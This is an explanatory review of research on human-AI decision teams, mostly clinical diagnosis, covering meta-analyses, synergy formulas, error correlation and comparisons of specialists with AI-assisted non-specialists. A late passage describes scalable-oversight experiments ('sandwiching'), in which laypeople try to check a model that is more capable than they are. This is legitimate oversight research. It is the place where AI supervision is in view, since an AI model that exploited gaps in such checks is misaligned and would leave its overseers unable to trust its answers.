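A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right. Only the interval for explanations without feedback excludes zero. The evidence that feedback mattered overall was weak, with the data about 2.4 times as likely under models in which it mattered as under models in which it didn't. That ratio was 21 among results with explanations and 0.59 among results without them, the latter slightly favouring no difference.

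Explanations could plausibly help when people also see the correct answers, because an explanation gives them something to check, such as the features of a case that led the AI to its answer. But a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation, and people who never see the correct answers can't learn which explanations to distrust. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference overall, but an average that mixes cases with and without this feedback could hide effects in opposite directions.

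The evidence for this is thin, however. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies, with tasks such as predicting reoffending, classifying product reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. When the AI gives explanations, the estimated difference between results with and without feedback is 0.60, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.94. Most importantly, none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped the team, such as having an AI whose mistakes were easier to see.

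Berger and colleagues tried to deal with this by adding each characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had coded to the analysis in turn. The effect kept the same direction in all 12 versions, but with so few studies, checking one characteristic at a time can't rule out that a combination of them explains it. They also examined three datasets that recorded every decision in order. People moved closer to a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from. This supports the idea that learning matters, but it is weaker evidence than experiments that randomise the feedback would give, and Berger and colleagues call for such experiments.

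If outcome feedback does help, some institutions could provide it more easily than others. A radiology department could train its staff with the AI on old scans whose diagnoses were settled by later tests. A court can do this only with defendants whom judges released. Because earlier judges already considered those defendants safer, feedback on them alone could mislead judges about when to trust a risk score.

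### Doctors with language models

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled ended just as chatbots were becoming common. A newer meta-analysis, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025), covers physicians who make diagnoses with the help of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its first version pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. The models included GPT-4 and Google's AMIE. Physicians who used a model did better than those who didn't, with a Hedges' g of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29).

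The update extends the search to June 2026 and pools 101 results from 42 studies, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). The average is now 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings, and the benefit varied considerably across medical fields and models. With nearly three times as many studies as before, the estimate is more precise but has changed little. Newer models could still help more than older ones, because the average combines them all.

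This measures augmentation, so it compares physicians using AI with unaided physicians and doesn't take the AI's own score into account. The gain is about a third of the 0.64 that Vaccaro and colleagues found. With a standard deviation of 12 points, it would raise physicians' scores from, say, 76% to a little under 79%. The effect may be smaller because physicians have less to gain than laypeople or because the tasks are different, and the larger figure probably includes some publication bias.

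Without the model's own score, nobody can tell whether these physicians improved on the model's diagnoses or made them worse. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled a separate set of studies, some of which also tested the model alone. In those, clinicians with a model didn't always do better than the model by itself.

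## When can a team be more accurate than both of its members?

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. If the team always keeps an answer that its members share, everything it gains or loses comes from those disagreements. Its accuracy is

$$T = b + (p + a)\,q$$

where b is the share of cases both get right, p the share only the person gets right, a the share only the AI gets right, and q the chance that the team sides with whoever is right when they disagree.

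The person alone scores b + p, and the AI alone scores b + a. So the team beats the person if q is above p/(p + a), and it beats the AI if q is above a/(p + a). Synergy requires q to be above both thresholds. The table shows this calculation for two invented teams with the same person but different AIs.

| | Middling AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 80% |
| AI alone | 75% | 92% |
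| Both right | 62% | 75% |
| Only the person right | 18% | 5% |
| Only the AI right | 13% | 17% |
| Both wrong | 7% | 3% |
| q needed to beat the person | 58% | 23% |
| q needed to beat the AI | 42% | 77% |

The person and the middling AI disagree on 31% of cases, and the person is right in 18 of every 31 disagreements (58%). The person is the more accurate of the two, so the team has to side with the right member in more than 58% of disagreements to beat the person. With the strong AI, the two disagree on 22% of cases and the AI is right in 17 of every 22 disagreements (77%), so the team has to side with the right member more than 77% of the time to beat the AI.

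Beating the person is much easier in the second team. Even tossing a coin over each disagreement would raise accuracy from 80% to 86%.

An equivalent way to write the condition for synergy is

$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{gap between the two accuracies}}{2 \times \text{share of cases in dispute}}$$

When two members are equally accurate, their team is more accurate than both if it picks the right answer in more than half of the cases where they disagree. It must be right more often in those cases when one member is more accurate than the other, especially if they rarely disagree. This is why synergy (beating both members) is easier with a middling algorithm, while a strong one makes augmentation (beating the human alone) easy and synergy hard.

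Synergy compares a team with its own members, so a team with synergy can still be less accurate than a team without it. If both teams side with the right member in 70% of disagreements, the first is 83.7% accurate and beats both its members, while the second is 90.4% accurate but less accurate than its AI.

The condition depends on the size of the gap between the person and the AI, not on which of them performs better. Yet in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams on average outperformed both members when people were better than the AI, but not when the AI was better. This is probably because people make the final decision and lean towards their own answers, which does little harm if they are usually right when they disagree with the AI, but a lot if the AI is usually right.

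### What clinicians did when they disagreed with an AI

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the same condition in a form that is easier to apply in a clinic. Suppose the team keeps any answer that the person and the AI agree on. Then it is more accurate than the AI exactly when decisions to overrule the AI are right more often than wrong, and more accurate than the person exactly when decisions to switch to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong.

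They then counted what happened in seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final one. The last two columns below are calculated from these counts.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | q achieved | q needed for synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 55% | 68% |
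| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% | 68% |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 69% | 58% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 52% |

Synergy appeared in the three datasets where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, if only by a point, and in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that clinicians in those four datasets overruled the AI too often. They kept their own wrong answer in 59% to 84% of the cases where only the AI was right, but gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in just 9% to 15% of the cases where only they were right. The endoscopists judging colorectal lesions, who achieved synergy, switched to the AI's answer in 77% of the cases where only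 it was right. Campagner and colleagues explain the lack of synergy differently, suggesting that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap".

Real teams also violate the assumption that an answer both members agree on is final. In the ulcerative colitis data, clinicians sometimes changed a diagnosis that the AI had agreed with, correcting 52 wrong answers and making 15 right ones wrong. Those changes account for about half of the team's small lead over the clinicians alone.

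Five of the seven datasets used a simulated AI, including all four that showed no synergy. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from only 288 readings by seven orthopaedists. The data illustrate the formula well, but they are weak evidence about how often clinicians achieve synergy with real systems.

### Errors that do not overlap

A team can only correct a mistake if one of its members avoided it. The usual measure of overlap is the *error correlation*, which is 0 when one member's mistakes are unrelated to the other's and 1 when both always fail on the same cases:

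$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e_H e_M}{\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}}$$

Here e_H and e_M are the error rates of the person and the machine. If their errors were unrelated, the person and the middling AI above would both be wrong in 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%, of cases. They are both wrong in 7%, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.12. For the team with the strong AI, it is about 0.13.

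More overlap between their errors would soon make synergy impossible. If the middling AI failed on every case that the person failed on, the two would disagree only on the 5% of cases that the person alone got right, and the best possible team would score 80%, the same as the person. If they never failed on the same case, they would disagree on 45% of cases, and a team that always chose the correct answer between them would get everything right.

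With the overlap in the table, a perfect chooser would score 93% with the middling AI and 97% with the strong one. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a team that picks one of its members' answers cannot beat a perfect chooser on any task. He proposes using the perfect chooser's score as the benchmark for complementarity. This standard is much stricter than synergy, because a team can score far below a perfect chooser and still beat both its members.

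People who do the same job tend to make the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, unaided participants were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time, but a majority vote of three people with unrelated errors would have been right 75.6% of the time. Shared errors therefore removed about two thirds of the possible gain. Participants' mistakes were less alike when they could all use the same AI during the task, with a score for shared errors falling from 47 to 26.

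An AI may be a better partner than a second person if it fails on different cases. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this with 1,200 photographs of everyday things such as chairs, dogs and trucks, each shown at four levels of distortion. They had 145 people sort the pictures into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks of the time, trained to varying degrees on distorted images, did the same task.

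The people and networks answered separately, and a statistical model combined their answers two at a time. The model used images with known labels to learn how much to rely on each kind of member. It also estimated a latent correlation, a measure of how closely two members' underlying evidence agrees rather than just whether both were wrong. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, and only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

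That difference affects how accurate a team can be. In a yes/no version of the model, two members who are each 80% accurate would together reach about 82% with a correlation of 0.7, 84% with 0.4 and 88% with 0. Adding a network to a person could therefore help more than adding a second person, even if the network was less accurate than the person. In this study, "complementarity" means that the mixed pair was more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a different test from synergy. It occurred only within a fairly narrow range where people and networks were about equally accurate.

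In the model, the weaker member contributes nothing when the latent correlation equals the ratio of the weaker member's ability to the stronger's, in the model's units. For the 80% person and the 75% AI, that point is about 0.80. With the 92% AI, the gap in skill is wider and the point falls to about 0.60, so the person's evidence must overlap much less with the AI's to be of any use.

### A proposed limit on error correlation

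Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim a sharper limit. They assume that both members answer a yes/no question using evidence with normally distributed noise of equal spread, and that each is more confident when the evidence is stronger. The team combines only their answers and confidence levels, without discussion. Under these assumptions, they say, the team can beat both members only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold ρ*. When both members have the same accuracy a, and a is close to 50%, the threshold is roughly a.

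They also apply this rule well away from 50%, saying for example that two members with 80% accuracy need a correlation below 0.8. Their formula doesn't support that. For two members with the same accuracy a, it reduces to a²/(1 − a), which gives 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the formula puts no limit on it at 80%. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the model that Steyvers and colleagues used, in which two equally accurate members always gain at least a little unless their evidence is perfectly correlated.

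The data are stronger evidence than the theorem. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 pairs of people and networks from the photograph experiment. The 2,153 pairs whose overlap was below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while the 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3, too little to distinguish from zero. The threshold is lower for questions with more possible answers. Pairs with low overlap clearly gained more, but a hospital shouldn't use this threshold to decide that a team cannot work.

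### Knowing whom to believe

Disagreements are useful only if something indicates who is right, and confidence is one such signal. On the most distorted photographs, a model that combined only the person's and the network's answers was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's confidence rating raised this to 68.6%, adding the network's confidence instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. A further correction for each side's habitual mistakes brought it to 74.8%. On the least distorted images, the same additions raised accuracy from 89.5% to 93.3%.

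Weighting judgments by confidence is an unusually easy improvement, because asking people how sure they are takes almost no effort. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the approach to language models. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, reports that the combined judgments can be better than either side's, even where the AI already outperforms the human.

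Private information is another signal of whom to believe. In Meehl's well-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer knows that the formula doesn't account for the injury, so there is little doubt that the observer should be believed. However, people often see such exceptions where there are none, and each override based on an imaginary exception lowers q as much as a justified one raises it.

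When a question has many possible answers, agreement is a third signal. There are many ways to get a diagnosis wrong, so two independent diagnosticians who name the same disease are more likely to be right than to have made the same mistake. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used agreement to combine diagnoses from doctors and language models. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 responses from physicians on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosing such cases. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases.

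Each contributor could list up to five diagnoses in order. A computer program matched different names for the same disease, then gave each diagnosis a score of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It multiplied each score by the contributor's weight. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one. The program learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested the result on the rest. If three equally weighted contributors all put the same disease second and different diseases first, the shared second choice scores 1.5 and wins. The group's first choice can therefore be a disease that none of its members ranked first, which is impossible for a team that only picks between two answers.

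Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models did so in 34% to 54%. When a model missed the diagnosis, a physician still listed it 30% to 38% of the time. That is below the physicians' overall rate of 51%, so the errors overlapped, but far from completely. When a physician missed the diagnosis, the models listed it 31% to 51% of the time.

One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. All five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, and adding a physician to them still improved accuracy. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved accuracy more than adding another physician did.

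These results come from pooling judgments after the fact. No physician saw a model's answer, so none could ignore good advice or accept bad advice. Zöller and colleagues didn't test whether physicians would use the pooled list well. They regard the gains as an upper limit for real practice, because the platform selects cases partly for their teaching value. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models miss fewer diagnoses, so there are fewer for physicians to catch.

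Pooling can work with a small group. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. It compares this with giving people AI advice and an explanation, and concludes in favour of independent judgments. For the tree, q in the formula is the second person's accuracy on the disputed cases, which are probably harder than average.

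### Why no simple rule is always safe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning a person's and an AI's probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident, can do worse than the less accurate member, unless the rule in effect always follows the same member. The proof assumes that both members are calibrated, so that among the patients to whom a member gives a 60% chance of illness, 60% are ill.

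Their proof constructs cases in which the rule fails. Suppose three of 12 patients are ill. The person can't tell the three ill patients from two of the healthy ones, and gives all five a 60% chance of illness. The AI can't tell the ill patients from the other seven healthy ones, and gives those ten a 30% chance. Each correctly gives everyone else 0%, so both are perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose the team follows whichever estimate is further from 50%. For the three ill patients, the AI's 30% is further from 50% than the person's 60%, so the team follows the AI and misses all three. It gets 9 of the 12 patients right, as the AI does, while the person gets 10. If we add another 12 patients for whom the person and the AI swap roles, each member gets 19 of 24 right, or 79%. The team gets 18, or 75%, which is worse than both.

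The team fails because it does not know how the two estimates relate. In this group, every patient whom one member rates at 60% and the other at 30% is ill. A team that had learned this from earlier cases would diagnose all 24 correctly.

The theorem leaves considerable room for good teams. It concerns guarantees, so a rule that fails on specially constructed cases may still do well on ordinary ones. It also covers only the count of right and wrong answers. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging the two estimates never does worse than the worse member. Peng and colleagues identify three further ways out:

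- One member makes the decisions, and the other overrules only when completely certain. A calibrated 95% is not enough, because that figure may no longer hold in the cases where the other member disagrees. Of course, a doctor who feels certain can still be wrong.
- The members' errors are independent, as in the classic results on majority voting. Nobody can simply assume this of a person and an AI.
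- The team has records of both members' past judgments and the true outcomes, from which it can learn whom to believe in which cases, or which cases to give to whom.

The last option is the most practical for a hospital, but it requires clinicians to record a judgment before they see the AI's. Ferrario and colleagues add that such a record describes past performance, and that researchers know little about whether a team's advantage lasts after the AI is updated or people change how they use it.

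### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Someone using a new AI model on a new kind of problem has no such records. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when that person can still be sure of benefiting. In their main model, people know how good their own numerical forecasts are and can see how the AI's forecasts compare with theirs. They know only a minimum for how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth.

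If the two sets of errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, a cautious adjustment based on the AI's forecast is certain to help on average. With positively correlated errors, a safe adjustment exists only if

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of the person's errors}}{\text{variance of the person's forecasts}}$$

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI or the worse the person has to be. This is a demanding standard, since it requires an improvement in every situation the person considers possible. Someone willing to accept some risk could use the AI more freely.

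Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.22 when they forecast the results of 43 social science experiments, and 0.96 on a set of general forecasting questions. The second figure needs caution because both people and the AI did worse on those questions than if they had answered 50% to every yes/no question. The average squared errors were 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the AI, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Something about the questions or the scoring may have pushed both sets of errors in the same direction.

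The researchers also tried prompts that told the AI to reason differently from people. The correlation became negative only when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. That prompt raised the squared error of the AI's own forecasts from 0.029 to 0.035. But combining those forecasts with the human ones gave an error about 6% lower than that of the best human-only forecast, compared with about 3% lower for the ordinary prompt. In this test, the least accurate version of the AI improved the combined forecast the most, though with only 43 experiments the difference could be due to chance.

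## Can a non-specialist with AI match a specialist?

Non-specialists with AI can sometimes match specialists. In several small studies of medical images, they scored as well as unaided specialists or better, but on harder diagnostic problems the specialists stayed ahead. If the AI alone is more accurate than the specialists, non-specialists can catch up by accepting most of its answers. If it is less accurate, they can catch up only through synergy, where the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone.

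### When the AI alone outscores the specialists

In endoscopic ultrasound, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a probe at its tip into the stomach or upper gut to examine the pancreas. Fujisawa, Kuwahara and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Crossover Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence‐Assisted System*, tested an AI that marks pancreatic tissue and possible tumours on the image. Five novices and three experts judged 12-frame sequences once with the AI and once without, four weeks apart.

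One task was to recognise pancreatic tissue, which appeared in half of 320 sequences. The AI alone was right 88.4% of the time. Novices scored 82.1% unaided and 87.0% with the AI, while experts scored 84.2% unaided and 88.0% with it. Assisted novices therefore scored 2.8 percentage points higher than unaided experts.

That lead could easily be luck. Fujisawa and colleagues didn't test this, but a rough calculation suggests that if all 1,600 novice readings and 960 expert readings were independent, two equally good groups would differ by at least this much about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for significance. But the readings aren't independent, because each doctor's habits affect all of that doctor's answers. With only three experts, one who scored nine points below the other two would lower the group's average by three points, which is more than the gap.

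The other task was to find tumours, which were present in half of 240 sequences. The assisted novices had a much larger lead here, with 86.4% accuracy against 74.6% for the unaided experts. The AI alone scored 86.7% and the assisted experts 79.6%. Even without the AI, the novices scored higher than the unaided experts, at 78.7%. The unaided experts caught more of the tumours than the assisted novices (93.6% against 88.7%), but they also reported a tumour in 44% of the sequences that had none, against 16% for the assisted novices.

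Accuracy gives equal weight to missed tumours and false alarms, but a doctor looking for pancreatic cancer would consider a missed tumour worse. With half the sequences showing a tumour, the unaided experts do less harm than the assisted novices if a missed tumour is more than about six times as harmful as a false alarm. If only a quarter showed one, it would have to be more than about 18 times as harmful. Fujisawa and colleagues suggest that experts in a clinic treat a faint finding as suspicious and then look again from another angle, which they couldn't do with the study's fixed frames.

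In *Impact of interaction between an artificial intelligence endoscopic support system and endoscopists* (Mizutani, Tsuji and colleagues, 2025), 12 non-experts and 14 experts looked for early tumours in 500 stomach images, 150 of which showed one. Non-experts caught 60.7% of the tumours unaided and 80.3% with the AI, while experts caught 66.4% and 83.5%. The AI alone caught 91.4%. Assisted non-experts therefore caught more tumours than unaided experts, and they didn't do so by raising many more false alarms, since specificity was between 89% and 93% for everyone.

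There are two problems with that 14-point lead. Everyone read the images unaided and then again with the AI, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The assisted scores are also estimates, which Mizutani and colleagues got by applying a statistical model's odds ratios to the unaided scores. The same method, when used to compare the AI with unaided experts, put the experts at 43.7%, although they actually caught 66.4%, so it seems to exaggerate differences. If it exaggerated the non-experts' gain by the same proportion on the model's log-odds scale, their corrected score with the AI would be about 74%, still eight points ahead of the unaided experts.

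In both studies, the assisted non-specialists outperformed the specialists because the AI did, and they added nothing to its overall accuracy. In the pancreas study, they scored slightly below the AI alone on both tasks. In the stomach study, their sensitivity for tumours was at least 11 percentage points lower than the AI's, at about the same specificity, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

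### When the AI is less accurate than the specialists

*Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (Angkurawaranon, Jitmahawong and colleagues, 2025) tested a much weaker AI. It uses a CT scan to classify the cause of a brain haemorrhage as a tumour, malformed blood vessels, or a "primary" bleed, for example from long-standing high blood pressure. It was 79% accurate on scans from the hospital where its developers trained it, but only 65% accurate on 69 scans from another hospital.

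The AI was less accurate than either group working alone, yet its help raised the 12 trainees' accuracy from 69% to 74% and the eight specialists' from 72% to 75%. Both groups therefore achieved synergy on average. The assisted trainees scored two points higher than the unaided specialists, but Angkurawaranon and colleagues didn't test that difference. Judging from the intervals they report for each group, the assisted trainees could plausibly be anywhere from two points behind the unaided specialists to six points ahead.

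The specialists were also a mixed group of general radiologists, emergency physicians and neurosurgeons, so not all of them specialised in reading brain scans. On the hardest cases, haemorrhages caused by malformed vessels, they recognised only 42% unaided, which is a low standard to match. The assisted trainees recognised 49%, so they still missed about half.

In a study of nerve disease, general neurologists with AI were still well behind specialists. De Lorenzo, Moretti and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, used 100 real cases of polyneuropathy, a disease of many nerves at once with many possible causes. GPT-4o named the right cause in 65.5% of them. Seventeen general neurologists were right 63.0% of the time before seeing its answers and 65.4% afterwards. The 19 specialists scored 74.0% unaided according to the abstract and 78.1%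 according to the detailed results, and seeing the AI's answers barely changed their score. Even using the lower figure, the specialists working unaided scored almost nine points higher than the generalists with AI.

The generalists did better when a correct diagnosis anywhere in their top three counted. On that measure the AI raised their score from 77.5% to 81.5%, but unaided specialists scored 90.2%. GPT-4o's most useful advice may have been about which confirmatory test to do next. It chose an appropriate one in 68.0% of cases, close to the specialists' 70.5% and far above the generalists' 53.0%.

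### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean equal

*Bridging the experience gap* (Yang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared three groups of 16 anaesthetists: juniors working alone, juniors using the language model DeepSeek-R1, and seniors with more than 15 years' experience and no AI. Each doctor wrote plans for 20 invented cases, and two experts who didn't know who had written them marked the plans out of 100 for accuracy. Juniors working alone averaged 61.7, juniors with the AI averaged 86.0, and seniors averaged 91.7. The study gave no score for the AI alone or for seniors with AI.

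The 5.7-point difference between the assisted juniors and the seniors was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), but that does not show that the two groups performed equally well. A significance test only measures how surprising the data would be if the groups were equal, and in a small study even a large real difference may not look surprising. The same caution applies to the juniors' safety scores, which Yang and colleagues describe as comparable to the seniors' although they were four points lower.

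The confidence interval for accuracy runs from the assisted juniors being 4.1 points better than the seniors to 15.5 points worse. The assisted juniors may therefore be slightly more accurate, or they may still trail by about half the 30 points that separated unaided juniors from seniors.

To show that two groups are about equally good, researchers must decide in advance how large a shortfall they would accept, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. This is a *non-inferiority test*. Fujisawa and colleagues ran one to check that the AI didn't lower the novices' specificity by more than eight points, but not to compare novices with experts. If anaesthetists would accept a shortfall of five points, the comparison with experts falls far short of passing. Even if the two groups were truly equal, a study would need about 80 doctors in each, rather than 16, to have an 80% chance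 of passing.

An average can also hide differences between tasks. The assisted juniors scored within two points of the seniors on drug choice and dosing, but on airway management they scored 78.5 against the seniors' 91.5, a highly significant difference. Yang and colleagues think that seniors manage the airway using pattern recognition from hands-on work, which a text model can't supply. The juniors also noticed only 22 of the 80 errors the researchers had planted in the AI's advice, which suggests they relied on it too much.

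The same problem affects *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels of experience, were each given five cases of rare blood disease. In an earlier test on 158 patient records, the best model, an early version of OpenAI's o1, included the right disease among ten suggestions 70.3% of the time. Without AI, doctors outside haematology and those just out of residency did significantly worse than the haematologists. After all the doctors saw the AI's ten suggestions, the groups no longer differed significantly.

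With seven doctors in a group, a moderate difference could remain without being statistically significant. The haematologists had also seen the AI's suggestions by then, so they weren't working unaided. But they didn't improve significantly with the AI, so the less experienced doctors probably closed much of the gap with unaided haematologists. When the right disease was missing from the AI's list, doctors mostly didn't improve, and some got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't help.

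### Who gains more from the AI?

The table compares the studies that report scores, in percentage points (marks out of 100 for anaesthesia). The stomach figures are for sensitivity and use the estimated assisted score. The nerve disease figures use the specialists' higher score.

| Task | AI alone against unaided specialists | Specialists' lead before AI | Non-specialists' gain from AI | Assisted non-specialists against unaided specialists |
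|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic tissue | +4.2 | 2.1 | 4.9 | +2.8 |
| Pancreatic tumours | +12.1 | −4.1 | 7.7 | +11.8 |
| Stomach tumours | +25.0 | 5.7 | 19.6 | +13.9 |
| Brain haemorrhage | −7 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Nerve disease | −12.6 | 15.1 | 2.4 | −12.7 |
| Anaesthesia | not tested | 30.0 | 24.3 | −5.7 |

In the studies where non-specialists with AI caught up with specialists, the specialists' initial lead was at most six points, and on pancreatic tumours they had none. AI did not close the largest gaps, which were in nerve disease and anaesthesia, although it raised non-specialists' performance in anaesthesia by 24 points. A hospital that wants to replace scarce specialists should therefore first find out how much better they are than its other staff at the exact task. None of these studies tested the people for whom this matters most, such as mid-level clinicians in Kenya who have no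 specialist to refer patients to.

When specialists also had the AI, they usually outperformed the non-specialists again. Assisted specialists led assisted non-specialists by one point on pancreatic tissue and brain haemorrhage, three on stomach tumours and 13 on nerve disease. They did not lead on pancreatic tumours, again because they raised so many false alarms.

The evidence is mixed on the common assumption that non-experts gain more from AI because they have more to learn from it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, 17 of which allowed a comparison between experts' and non-experts' gains. Nine of the 17 found similar gains, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts.

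This count treats small and large differences alike, and a study that finds "similar" gains may have been too small to detect a difference. Jackson and colleagues also included only studies with at least 30 participants. That was sensible, because eight doctors can't show how doctors in general differ, but it excludes most of the studies in the table and much of the research on medical images.

The review also covers a different question from whether non-specialists can match specialists. If AI improves both groups' performance equally, the gap between them stays the same, but non-specialists with AI may still outperform specialists without it.

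Some studies suggest why experts might gain less from AI. In four of the five that measured attitudes, experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful. They followed its advice less often in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear pattern. Trusting the AI less makes experts less accurate when it is right but protects them when it is wrong. Two studies found that experts were less likely to accept incorrect advice.

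### Laypeople and an unreliable chatbot

AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem because they want to know how people could check the work of an AI that knows more than they do. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called *sandwiching*, in which the AI is better than ordinary people at a task but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI, and researchers compare the results with the experts' answers.

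*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this test, run at the AI company Anthropic. Participants could chat freely with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a roughly 5,000-word story, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

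| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored much higher than either people or the model alone, but well below the experts. The expert scores are only a rough guide. The expert score for the exam is its creators' guess at what a committee of experts would get, and the expert score for the stories comes from readers with no time limit.

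The experiment also had only five people per task, and Bowman and colleagues dropped the best performer from each because that person had outscored the model without help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which people overseeing a real AI couldn't do, although their scores rose by less than a point on average between the first and second halves.

Participants said they learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long arguments. Some asked it about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time to see whether its answers contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and checked it against the text.

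A later reanalysis suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people did worse on Bowman's exam questions when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. That strategy is enough to beat both people alone and the model alone, as long as people know things the model doesn't, and it requires no skill at spotting the model's mistakes. The pattern isn't conclusive, because people probably have longer conversations about harder questions. The strategy also doesn't explain the gains on the stories, where people could check the answers.

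Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that their participants were unlikely to know anything about, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of these two-option questions correctly. The 192 participants scored 55% before talking to the model, barely better than guessing. They scored 71% afterwards, which was still significantly worse than the model alone.

Showing people the model's arguments for both options helped them when its answer was wrong, but didn't significantly raise their accuracy overall. In a second study, 106 people saw GPT-4's answer and then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Their accuracy was 73% to 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4.

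So the synergy in Bowman's experiment disappeared when people had little knowledge of their own to contribute. If non-specialists know nothing that the AI doesn't and can't check its answers, they can't be expected to do better than the AI, so they could match a specialist only if the AI can. In practice, they do slightly worse than the AI.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Participants in those experiments could paste the whole question into the chat, but patients have to decide which symptoms to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 1,298 adults in the UK. Some secondary accounts call the participants physicians, but they were members of the public. *AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the study, also describes them that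 way. The results are best read as a lower limit on what a person with AI can do, since the participants had the least medical training of any group here and used models from 2024.

Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, written as if it were happening to them. They named the relevant medical conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the scenarios and supplied the correct answers. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

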